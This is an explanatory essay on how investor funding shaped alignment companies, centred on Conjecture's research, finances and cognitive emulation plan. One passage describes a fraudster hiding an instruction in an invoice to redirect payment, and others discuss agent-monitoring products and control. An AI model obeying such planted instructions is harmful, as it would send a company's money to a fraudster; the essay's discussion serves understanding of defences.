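# How venture-funded alignment companies changed their research to fit products they could sell

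## How investor money puts a deadline on alignment research

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. An alignment company is a for-profit firm whose founders said its main purpose was to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Investors have funded a number of these firms, and several later changed what they researched. Conjecture, which opened in London in 2022, is the fullest example. Its staff started with basic research and moved on to building AI systems for sale, and in March 2026 its chief executive announced that the project was ending. A company may change its research because it needs revenue, which is the cause critics tend to blame, because the research failed, or because its leaders came to see the danger differently. These causes can look much the same from outside.

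The best-known alignment method is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind they preferred. This depends on people being able to judge the answers, and Delaney, Guest and Williams explained in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that judging gets harder as models improve. So some researchers build AI critics to help the human judges. Others work on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Still others work on theory, looking for exact definitions of vague notions like "agency" in the hope that someone could one day design a safe system from principles.

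The difference between alignment and the neighbouring field of control matters commercially. The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and control as monitoring a finished system and stepping in where needed. A business that uses somebody else's model can buy control, but it usually can't do much about alignment, which happens where the model is made.

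### Why a company and not a charity

Most organisations that work only on AI safety are non-profits that depend on grants from a small number of donors, which makes their funding fragile. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (Singla, 2026) gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Venture capital, which investors provide in exchange for shares in young companies, is far more plentiful. *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) puts the amount that went into AI in 2025 at about $190 billion. It compares the $180 million that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised in a single round to what some of the largest safety grantmakers give out in a year.

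Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, changed from a non-profit project into a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. In its announcement, Apollo cited growing demand for its tests and the difficulty of meeting that demand as a non-profit. Luthien, a much smaller group, said it switched because it had joined a start-up programme that only takes for-profit companies, and because grants "move slower than the market we're trying to shape."

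Investors need their successes to cover their failures, which takes larger returns than people outside the business tend to expect. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an investor buys a fifth of each of ten companies for $10 million apiece, and nine of them fail completely. The tenth has to return $100 million for the investor to break even, so that company must come to be worth $500 million. A consultancy that does careful safety work and pays its staff for thirty years is no use to this investor. Hobbhahn (2026), Apollo's chief executive, conceded in *The case for AGI safety products*, a defence of for-profit safety work, that a lot of good safety research might make money on a small scale without ever being a business that investors would back.

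### An invented company's first 24 months

Now take an invented company that raises $10 million. It employs 22 people at $180,000 each, which comes to $3.96 million a year, and it spends another $1.04 million a year on computing. It has no income. Its burn rate, the amount by which spending exceeds income, is therefore $5 million a year. Its runway, the time until the money is gone, is cash divided by burn rate:

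$10 million ÷ $5 million a year = 2 years, or 24 months.

In practice, though, the researchers have less than 24 months. If a new round takes six months to raise, the founders need something to show by month 18. An idea that would pay off in month 30 does not help them, however good it is. Fundraising also takes time away from research. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) describes safety founders who raised "too little, too late" and then spent time on investors instead of alignment.

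Sales of $1 million a year from the first day would cut the annual burn rate to $4 million, extend the runway to 30 months, and give the founders until month 24. They could get about the same extension by cutting all spending on computing or by dismissing five or six of the 22 staff. Even a founder with no commercial instincts might therefore start looking for customers.

But somebody has to build the product and answer the customers' emails. Say five of the 22 people do that. The other 17 then have 30 months for research, or 510 person-months. Without any sales, all 22 would have had 24 months, or 528 person-months. The company lasts six months longer but does slightly less research. (The break-even point is a little over four people working on the product.) The sales also give the company evidence to show the next investors, who will want sales to grow, so there is pressure to move a sixth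 person from research to the product. Real companies are messier than this example, and few have sales on day one, which makes the trade-off worse for research.

The size of the invented round is realistic. New Market Pitch (2026), a seller of market reports, put the median funding round for AI safety companies in 2025 at $9 million, in *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*

### Which safety work has customers

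Three funding announcements over eight days in November 2026 suggest that there is a market for overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Pretxt raised $5 million to supervise agents in real time (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*). Vero Security raised $11 million to police the AI tools and agents that staff use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*). Dante Security, which had found that webpages could trick agents, raised $10 million to trace workplace agents and give each one a human owner (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*).

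All of this is control or security work. The customers are businesses that want to use agents but are nervous about it. Casper and colleagues call reliability and security concerns "leading bottlenecks to adoption" of agents, and businesses will pay to resolve them. Apollo has moved in the same direction. Its first product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and can restrain them, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo update May 2026*.

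The customers used to be different. Eric Ho, a software founder who published a list of ideas for for-profit alignment organisations in December 2023, thought that the big AI developers then wanted three services: red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), evaluations, and human-labelled data. He guessed that this was a small market with a few large customers. A founder at Coordinal Research was still finding it hard in 2025 to name big markets for important safety work outside cybersecurity and evaluations, in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*

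New Market Pitch counted 54 AI safety funding rounds worth about $1.43 billion between January 2024 and May 2026, and found that evaluation, robustness and monitoring took about 89% of the money in the first five months of 2026. However, three deals made up four fifths of that money, and one went to LMArena, which ranks models largely by users' votes on their answers and counts as AI safety only under a generous definition. The count is decent evidence that investors are drawn to measuring and monitoring models, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the money lowers the risks that alignment companies were founded to reduce.

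Interpretability is a borderline case. In 2023, Ho thought it was still early as a business, but in 2026 Hobbhahn included it in his list of sellable fields.

Some safety work has no obvious buyer. Hobbhahn dismissed nearly all theoretical work, and most work on AI governance, as the basis for a business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies an old economic explanation to AI safety: exploratory research costs a lot up front, and much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Negative results are the clearest example, because a team that spends a year showing that a promising method fails saves other teams that year but has nothing to sell. Safety research can also create legal risk for a developer. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that a company is easier to find negligent when something goes wrong if it has already demonstrated how its own kind of product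 might deceive people. Warnings against building a technology at all are hard to sell because the obvious customer is the company that would have to stop building it.

Delaney and colleagues also have the best figures on how commercial incentives affect published research, though the figures are two years old and cover large companies, not start-ups. They sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, accounted for 39%. Attempts to build AI that is safe by design, for instance with formal proofs, accounted for 3%, and studies of deliberately misaligned models for 1%. Interpretability accounted for 24% even though it has no obvious way of earning money, so these companies do pay for some research they can't sell. A start-up with 24 months of cash can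 afford less of this research.

Theory also gives some support to the sorting. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one developer of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The competing firms generally invested more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit, but the developer could invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private firms also have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

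A law could change this by creating customers, and mandatory outside audits of AI developers are the clearest candidate. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). It is awkward for an auditor to upset a developer that hired it and can drop it next year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance might also pay for some shared safety research, but insurers would have little reason to fund speculative new kinds of AI unrelated to the products they insure. The most exploratory work would still need funding from donors or governments.

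### The case for selling safety, and the case against

Hobbhahn makes the most careful argument in favour, partly because it is conditional. He expects the AI that matters most, systems able to automate AI safety research, to be a scaled-up version of today's. If so, developers who build a tool to catch an ordinary customer's coding agent misbehaving in 2026 will learn something about catching a much more capable agent later. Customers supply both money and a stream of real failures to learn from. Hobbhahn also thought one could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, which few donors can provide. That is roughly ten to a hundred times the yearly computing budget of the invented company above.

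This only works if lessons from one kind of system carry over to the other. Hobbhahn acknowledged this, and added that nobody had yet verified it in practice, even for monitoring, his best example. If the lessons don't carry over, a company gets "pulled sideways". In one scenario he described, a firm starts out selling safety evaluations to AI developers, but they also ask for capability evaluations and training environments, which pay better. In another, the developers are too small a market, and the firm drifts towards ordinary business customers with no clear argument for why this helps.

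Mawby and Landes are less worried about drift. They argued that revenue is a reality check, whereas a non-profit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it keeps persuading grantmakers. They called mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a bad idea. They have a point, since plenty of grant-funded research goes nowhere and has no customers who could cancel. But revenue only shows that somebody wanted the product. A customer can tell whether a monitor caught the deletion of a database last week, but not whether it would catch a system much cleverer than any now running. And if drift towards revenue counts as learning, it is hard to say when a company has gone wrong.

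Woods (2025) makes roughly this objection in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*. Non-profits distort their founders' incentives slightly, because they have to please donors, but the donors usually want to improve the world too. For-profits "massively distort your incentives", because customers mostly want their own lives to get better straight away, and moving fast is worth nothing if the direction is wrong. Woods accepts that some research is so expensive that only a handful of donors could fund it, and that a founder they have turned down may have no other option. She advises trying a non-profit first.

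Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator who now runs a fund for AI safety companies, wrote in *How profits can drive AI safety* that investors in safety start-ups "are chasing returns". He expects safety to follow as a side effect, much as cybersecurity made internet commerce possible. But he listed existential threats from misaligned systems, which alignment companies exist to address, among the dangers that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to fix.

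Another worry is that effective safety products do harm by speeding up AI development, since good monitoring makes agents more useful and development more profitable. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay suggested asking whether the capabilities team at a company that cared nothing for safety would build the same product. The reply defended monitors, saying they might well make commercial AI more effective but were quite unlikely to push the most advanced systems forward. That seems right for a small firm selling monitors, but it is less reassuring for a firm that builds its own models.

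Critics are quickest to cite the track record of safety companies, but this argument rests on few cases. A commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay wrote that such companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". The reply was that there were too few examples to establish a pattern, and that Anthropic was the strongest one. Another critic, commenting on the Coordinal founder's post, first said that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier models.

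### Four explanations for an agenda shift

An agenda shift is a lasting change in the questions an organisation puts its people and money into. An agenda shift at an alignment company has four obvious explanations: money ran short, the research failed, the founders changed their minds about the risk, or the people who pursued the old agenda left.

A company that has investors may still change its research for other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with donors rather than investors, was historically one of the main proponents of theoretical work on agency. Delaney and colleagues recorded that the institute moved away from this work after growing pessimistic that it would yield significant results in time. Investors can also shape a field without changing any company's research, by choosing which companies to fund. Seldon Lab, the programme that Luthien joined,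 would not have admitted a theorist, because it recruited teams working on AI security and assurance and aimed to help them find paying customers and further funding.

To tell the explanations apart one has to look at dates and at what the company gave up.

| Explanation | Timing | What the company drops | People and statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money ran short | The shift comes as the runway shortens, or after a round fails or disappoints | Work without a buyer, including work that was going well | Founders praised the old agenda until shortly before; researchers leave afterwards |
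| The research failed | The shift follows bad results, even with cash in the bank | The failed line, while other unsellable work continues | Technical doubts appear in print before the shift |
| The view of the risk changed | The shift follows an outside event, such as a surprisingly strong new model | Whatever the new view makes pointless, including things that sell | Founders argue for the new view in public, and at some cost to the business |
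| Key people left | Departures come first | The leavers' own projects | The company tries to replace them, or says that it can't |

What people said before a decision deserves more weight than how they explained it later. Hobbhahn, warning about motivated reasoning, noted that for almost every decision that trades safety progress for profit, there is some argument that it will be better in the long run. A founder might argue, for example, that selling capability tests pays for more safety work. That may be true, but the founder can sincerely believe it and still be wrong about what drove the decision. Apollo Research's earlier statements do support its case, since it has publicly raised the possibility of becoming a company since 2023.

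Choices that lose a company money are even better evidence of its motives. Shortage of money is a poor explanation for dropping a product that was selling, but a very good one for laying off theorists and keeping the sales team two months before the cash runs out.

Money and failure are the hardest explanations to separate, because how long a company's money will last partly determines what counts as failure. A line of research that needs three years looks disappointing at month 18, and the founders may honestly report that it did not work. The invented company's deadline is set by its bank balance. Donor-funded researchers also have a deadline if they think powerful AI is coming soon, but they can revise it because it is a guess about the world.

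## Conjecture's first year: alignment research with products planned

Conjecture (2022) introduced itself on 8 April 2022 as "a new alignment startup". Its founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained large language models and gave them away. Most of Conjecture's early staff had also been members. Alfour had run a company that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a commercial copy of UK company records, dates the incorporation to 9 March 2022.

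The announcement said the company's investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Conjecture's founders believed that "being a for-profit company with products on the market" was their best option because they could raise money quickly and remain free to expand alignment research. If they appealed to many investors, they could choose those who supported the mission and then offer researchers security "over the course of years", a bold promise given that venture-funded companies typically have short runways.

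The founders also said that they kept "complete control of the company". Leahy wrote in the comments under the announcement that the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and that he held the only board seat, with a triple vote if the board ever grew. Investors therefore could not change Conjecture's research by outvoting the founders, though they could still decline to invest again.

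### Products to be decided later

In a footnote to the word "products", Conjecture promised to ask many researchers to gauge the risks before releasing them, but did not say what the products would be. Over the following days, people asked for more detail in the comments and in a question session called *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022).

Leahy said Conjecture had not yet decided what to sell. It might offer access to useful models, interpretability tools, or software as a service. The company planned to spend the first few months on infrastructure and models, then build prototypes, try them out and develop the most popular. Leahy expected the commercial side to be easy because "economic opportunities are falling from the sky like candy", and he said the investors wanted "progress" more than profit.

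The AI researcher Ethan Perez challenged the whole idea, arguing that donors sympathetic to AI safety seemed to have plenty of money, that products take a lot of work, and that profitable AI products tend to speed up the race between developers. Leahy replied that when Conjecture was starting out, the founders wanted an investment of about eight digits (at least $10 million), and safety donors rarely gave that much to unproven teams. He said those donors had also set more conditions than the "laissez-faire" venture capitalists. Separate teams would build the products on top of Conjecture's internal models, he said, so alignment researchers would not have to. To address the concern about the race, he said Conjecture would keep up with the state of the art without pushing past it.

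The reply about separate teams is the weakest of the three, because separate teams still depend on the same limited funds. The separation was also incomplete, since Leahy gave products as one of three reasons for training large models in-house.

That April, Leahy wrote that if the big donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work, "this would of course change our strategy". The founders therefore saw products as a way to pay for research, and said so before they had any reason to justify a change. Within five years, they wanted to be able to spend a billion dollars on many small teams, each pursuing a different approach to alignment.

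### Simulators, the history of ideas and Refine

Conjecture's first agenda included a new way of thinking about language models, which two people writing together as "janus" set out in *Simulators*, a long essay published in September 2022. Conjecture's researchers suggested that a model like GPT-3 is better understood as a simulator than as an agent pursuing a goal, which is how alignment theorists often pictured a dangerous AI. The model has learned to continue all sorts of text, so it can imitate whatever writer or character the text implies. The researchers called these characters simulacra. If a model continues a villain's speech, for example, the villain has aims, but it doesn't follow that the model does.

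*Simulators* became the company's best-known piece of writing, but janus left Conjecture in late 2022, according to a 2023 assessment of the company by two anonymous critics. The company was narrowing its research at about the same time. It is hard to know whether the researchers' departure was a cause or a result of the decline in this line of work.

Adam Shimi led work on the history and philosophy of alignment, safety research that clearly had no buyer. The aim was to map the different approaches, translate between them and recover ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon.

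Shimi also ran Refine, an incubator for people who wanted to develop their own alignment ideas. Fellows came to London for three months and received travel, housing and a stipend of about $3,000 a month. They did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda, and Leahy said the incubator had "absolutely nothing to do with our for profit work". Refine aimed to produce researchers with "radically different agendas", and Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scored the first group at zero out of five by that measure. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still working on an agenda, another had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to build more skills first.

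Shimi blamed the design of the programme more than the participants. Refine had advertised mainly in places that alignment people already read, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. It had also spent too little time at the start finding flaws in existing models of the problem. The participants wrote about 25 posts between them, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

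Conjecture nevertheless planned no second Refine group. Shimi's reasons were that other programmes were already training alignment researchers well and that the philosophical work was more neglected. A shortage of money was probably not a major reason, since stipends for five people over three months come to only about $45,000. Housing and Shimi's time would have added to that, but the total was still small for a company that had raised millions.

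### Secrecy by default

Conjecture also started with a policy of not publishing its work unless an internal review approved it. Leahy thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious alignment research on current models would turn up ways to make AI systems more capable. Such ideas can't be taken back once they are public. Conjecture adopted the policy because EleutherAI had found this risk hard to manage as an open community.

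The policy could frustrate outsiders. In the question session, someone asked whether interpretability tools built for current models would also work on more general systems. Leahy said yes, but would not explain why until he had put the explanation through an internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had concluded and apparently got no answer. Conjecture published the policy in July 2022, hoping others would copy it. By November no other organisation had publicly done so, and Conjecture knew of only one that had privately adopted something similar. Because of the policy, Conjecture's published work may not include all of its research.

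### Two attempts to find the parts of a neural network

Interpretability produced the most technical work of the first year. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, many of which stand for more than one thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both dog noses and metal poles.

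Researchers often get around this by looking for directions, which are particular mixtures of neurons that seem to carry a single meaning. But a direction's meaning can change with the size of the activity. When the team scaled up the network's internal activity for a picture of a cougar, without changing its direction, the network's answer changed to cheetah, which couldn't happen in a purely linear network.

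The reason is that neurons switch on and off. In the kind of network the team mostly discussed, a neuron computes

output = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. Each neuron therefore splits the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary. Thousands of neurons cut it into a vast number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Inside any one polytope the same neurons are on, and the network does the same simple linear calculation (plus a constant) for every input. The team suggested that meanings belong to groups of neighbouring polytopes.

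They tested three predictions, using the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

- Small regions should each have one meaning. This mostly held up. When the team grouped similar activations, most groups had a clear theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. But directions found with a standard method also turned out to have mostly single meanings, which weakened the case for replacing them.
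- Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The team measured density as the number of neurons that switch on or off between two images, divided by the distance between the two activations. The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew in later layers, and an untrained network did not show it.
- As activity is scaled up, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly right. The team found a dense shell of boundaries when they scaled the activity down, but the answer often changed far outside that shell, where there were few boundaries.

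The paper asked whether the extra complexity was worth it and answered, "The short answer is that we're not sure."

The second attempt has had a longer life. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published it in December 2022 as an interim report. They started from a finding by Anthropic that networks probably store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. This is called superposition, and it works because only a few features are active at any moment. The three researchers wanted to separate the features again with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds the original activity from a large dictionary of possible features while using as few of them as it can. Its training minimises

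loss = reconstruction error + α × average size of the dictionary coefficients

where the coefficients state how strongly each dictionary entry is active. A larger α forces the autoencoder to use fewer entries. If α is too small it uses too many, and if α is too large it stops reconstructing the data.

Conjecture's researchers first tried the autoencoder on artificial data, with 512 known features squeezed into 256 dimensions. To their surprise, it recovered the features almost completely. It worked over nearly a tenfold range of α, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Results on a small language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes learned rather different features, and the team couldn't tell whether any of them were the true ones. They also warned that using the method on the largest models might cost more than training those models, and wondered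 whether they should continue.

Other people continued the work. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication, reproduced the result on artificial data and reported that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced it. It came with public code because Conjecture's was proprietary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) called the method "a popular approach" and cited the Conjecture report first, but its title points to a problem with the method, which also finds "interpretable" features in networks that have learned nothing. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still cited the report more than three years after it appeared. Researchers haven't settled how useful the method is, and the references in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) include papers on both sides.

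Conjecture's results only partly support the theory that it changed direction because its research had failed. The polytope work had led to little, but the sparse autoencoder work was promising enough for a larger company to take up. In December 2022, however, the autoencoder work was still an uncertain result on artificial data, and no customer would have paid for it.

### The company's own verdict

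By then Conjecture (2022) had already written, in a retrospective on its first eight months dated 23 November, that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Companies rarely criticise their own work this openly, especially while hiring, and Conjecture was advertising at least nine roles at the time.

In the retrospective, Conjecture assessed each part of its agenda. It considered the practical value of the polytope work "negligible" so far, because the work had not let anyone do anything new. *Simulators* had taken months of work and had been popular, but experienced researchers with their own intuitions about language models had not found it helpful. The philosophical work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". Conjecture was happier with its engineering and its support for other training programmes in London, though it counted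 neither as progress on alignment.

Conjecture also listed mistakes in how it had worked. Researchers had spent too long polishing their work, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because they thought it would help raise money. Senior staff had spent much more time than they expected on the usual alignment donors. For "a few months" the company had shaped its research to make it easy for those donors to understand, which had slowed the work.

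As that last admission shows, fundraising did distort Conjecture's research in 2022, but the company was trying to impress alignment funders. Venture capitalists had so far asked for rather little, which complicates the usual story about venture capital.

Conjecture responded by moving to much shorter research cycles, and said that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the six months before that. It also promised to publish faster, even if some results were "stupid", while keeping dangerous information secret. It began to work on coordination with other AI developers, which it had at first dismissed as hopeless.

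Readers mostly welcomed the candour. In a comment on the forum version (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed that Conjecture had not yet reached the hard core of alignment, and strongly supported publishing short, unpolished experiments. Alex Flint was more doubtful about speed, commenting that people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done it by "staring at the problem" for long periods. Flint also asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in a two-week sprint.

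Ben Pace worried more about Conjecture's products, which sounded "potentially like the beginning of the end". Pace wrote that the company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that its attention would be off alignment for that long. But Pace also said that Conjecture had turned out far more competent and focused on alignment than expected, and did not know what else it should do if rich donors would not fund it.

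### Where the money came from, and where it didn't

The anonymous critics put Conjecture's 2022 funding at roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and counted at least 22 staff by 2023. The hypothetical company described earlier was about the same size and had enough money for two years. Conjecture's actual costs may have been quite different. It hired gradually, which would have saved money, but it offered salaries to match the big technology companies and trained its own models.

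Company records suggest that Conjecture raised more money at some point. Endole's figures imply that it owed about £21 million at the end of 2023 and that nearly all of this debt disappeared during 2024. Its cash fell by only £4.8 million that year, so it can't have paid off most of the debt from its own cash. A likely explanation is that investors had made loans that later converted into shares, which is common in young companies. If so, Conjecture had raised well over $10 million by the end of 2023. The figures do not show how much of it arrived in 2022, and the accounts behind them were unaudited.

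The critics also said Conjecture had sought a second round of funding from investors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of AI safety research. They said that these funders gave much less than the company had asked for when they did give money, and that the round "largely failed", so Conjecture turned back to venture capital.

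Conjecture called the assessment "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, so it neither confirmed nor denied that the round had failed. It said that in August 2022 it had shared plans and documents with the FTX Future Fund team and about 15 regrantors, people the fund trusted to give away part of its money. It accused the critics of relying mostly on these confidential discussions. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material was public information or their own impressions.

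Conjecture wrote in its retrospective, months before the dispute with its critics, that it did not believe alignment funders had the capacity to support its plans. It wished it had started on products earlier and focused more on venture capital.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, twelve days before the retrospective appeared. Conjecture lost a prospective funder in the Future Fund, and one of its named investors was ruined. The retrospective mentioned only "recent events", almost certainly meaning FTX, and said that alignment funding had been heavily constrained even before them. When it was published, Conjecture already had a product team, some early demonstrations and a name for its product arm, Lemma Labs. Twelve days was very little time to do all that, so the collapse probably strengthened a decision the founders had already made.

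In the retrospective, Conjecture attributed the change in its working methods to poor results and the narrowing of its research to a shortage of money. It still believed that the field needed many different bets, but "given that we have a limited amount of funding available" it would concentrate on a single agenda. The company volunteered this explanation at the time, which makes it good evidence that funding was the reason. Still, the single agenda it had in mind that November was to combine interpretability, the study of language models, philosophy and research tools. It had not yet announced cognitive emulation, the plan that replaced this work in 2023.

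The main events of the first year came in this order:

| Date | Research | Money and organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | | Conjecture incorporates in the UK |
| 8–9 April 2022 | Founders announce the first agenda | They name their investors and answer questions about products |
| July 2022 | Conjecture publishes its secrecy policy | |
| August 2022 | Refine participants publish early posts | Conjecture shares its plans with about 15 regrantors and the FTX Future Fund team, by its own account |
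| September 2022 | janus publishes *Simulators*; the polytope work appears as a forum post on 23 September | |
| 11 November 2022 | | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 22 November 2022 | The polytope paper appears | |
| 23 November 2022 | Retrospective reports little progress on alignment and plans a single agenda | Conjecture announces Lemma Labs and regrets not starting on products sooner |
| 24 November 2022 | Shimi reports that Refine missed its target and plans no second group | |
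| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge publish the sparse autoencoder report | A hiring round for at least nine roles closes on 16 December |
| Late 2022 (exact date unknown) | | The authors of *Simulators* leave, according to the critics |

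## Conjecture from 2023 to 2026: selling cognitive emulation, then closing

Conjecture announced its single agenda on 25 February 2023, three months after promising one. The plan, called cognitive emulation or CoEm, was to build AI from bounded steps that imitate human reasoning and that people can check. *Cognitive Emulation* called this the company's "primary safety proposal and research direction" but explained little about how to do it. Conjecture wrote that it would keep most of the technical details private because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. It gave a fuller account of the method a year later, in an anniversary post by Leahy.

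Conjecture wanted to emulate the steps of a person's thinking, rather than the individual neurons in a brain, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each step could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

Conjecture called any computation "Magic" if nobody knew why it worked. Developers usually make a model more capable by adding Magic, in practice by training a bigger network with more computing power. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it was used. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default but lets programmers lift the protection inside sections marked "unsafe", so that anyone who reads the program later knows where to look for those errors.

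### The method, and an invoice

According to Leahy's anniversary post, Conjecture's engineers first broke a task into "primitive building blocks". They then made each block reliable, mainly by fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrow set of examples), using synthetic data (computer-generated examples), and writing scaffolding (ordinary software that passes information to a model and handles its output). They combined the blocks to do larger tasks.

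Office work suits this approach. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, described the target as anything you could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. Paying a supplier's invoice is a good example. A CoEm version (invented here) might look like this:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Copy the order number, the amount and the list of goods from the invoice | Fine-tuned language model |
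| 2. Find the order with that number | Database |
| 3. Check that the amounts match and that nobody has already paid | Ordinary software |
| 4. Judge whether the goods on the invoice are the goods on the order | Fine-tuned language model |
| 5. Prepare a payment to the account on file, or record the problem | Ordinary software |
| 6. Approve or refuse the payment | A member of staff |

Step 4 needs some judgement, because the order might list "copier paper, 5 boxes" and the invoice "A4 white, 25 reams". There is no reason to use a language model for step 3, which needs no judgement.

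To build step 1, the engineers could generate 50,000 fake invoices from a list of made-up orders. They would already know the right answer for every invoice, so they could train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. They could test step 4 separately, and if the whole system later made a mistake, they could use the record to find the step that caused it.

The arithmetic shows why Conjecture cared so much about individual steps. If a model gets a step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then the chance of getting n steps right is

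p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Suppose the model has probability p = 0.99 of getting each step right. If it does all five steps before the approval, it handles an invoice correctly with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so it mishandles about 49 invoices in every 1,000. If it does only steps 1 and 4 and the ordinary software never fails, it mishandles about 20. If fine-tuning then raises its accuracy to 99.9% at both steps, it mishandles about 2.

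Leahy promised more than this, writing that the blocks worked with "perfect accuracy" and that a CoEm that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times "without fault". The post included no test results for either claim. Both are also hard to believe for any step that has to read what people write. Real invoices, unlike tidy fake ones, can have coffee stains or handwriting across the total. Still, a business would probably be happy with two mistakes in a thousand if it could trace them.

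### What CoEm was supposed to make safe

The invoice system also shows what Conjecture meant by "bounded". A fraudster might hide a sentence in an invoice that says to send the money to a different bank account. An AI agent with access to the company's email and bank might follow that instruction. The model in step 1 can only fill in an order number, an amount and a list of goods, so it couldn't change the account even if it tried to follow the instruction. It could copy the wrong amount, but step 3 would probably catch that.

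Conjecture hoped to get the same kind of assurance for much more powerful AI. It said the goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", where an AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Developers would know what a system could do before they switched it on, and they could keep it within roughly human abilities. Conjecture chose the human range because existing laws and institutions more or less work for people. As a test, it proposed that you should be able to replace the humans in any scheme with CoEms without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

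Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) added some design rules. The company would not rely on ever-larger models or autonomous agents. It would avoid big black boxes, keep a human involved, and not let an automatic training process shape a system's behaviour from end to end. If this worked, the main danger would shift from misalignment to misuse by people. Conjecture accepted that a malicious or careless user could still do terrible damage with a CoEm.

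Conjecture acknowledged that none of this would solve alignment. It planned to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research before anyone deployed the first AGI. In 2024 Leahy said the company was working on "control", which he described as a subproblem of the "monumentally harder" problem of alignment. He meant designing a system whose limits are known, not monitoring a finished one. A company founded to scale up alignment research was now working on an easier, related problem. That problem was also much easier to build a product around and sell, though the change may have been sensible anyway, since nobody had solved alignment.

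### The objections

Many readers of the February proposal wanted to know what Conjecture's researchers would do day to day. Garrett Baker asked for a concrete research path and bet that alignment problems would appear once there was one. A follow-up post in March, *Questions about Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, asked what the building blocks were, which past systems had been both powerful and understandable, and what would count as a CoEm experiment. Another reader thought Conjecture had listed desirable properties and left out the "how". Leahy's 2024 post outlined an answer to the question about building blocks but described no experiments.

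A more damaging objection came from a reader who played chess at a modest level. This player still looked only a few moves ahead, as they had when they were a beginner. They had improved mostly by developing a feeling for good positions over many games, and they couldn't put that feeling into words. If people don't know how they make a judgement, engineers can't write it out as readable steps. They have to train a network to imitate the judgement, which brings back the Magic.

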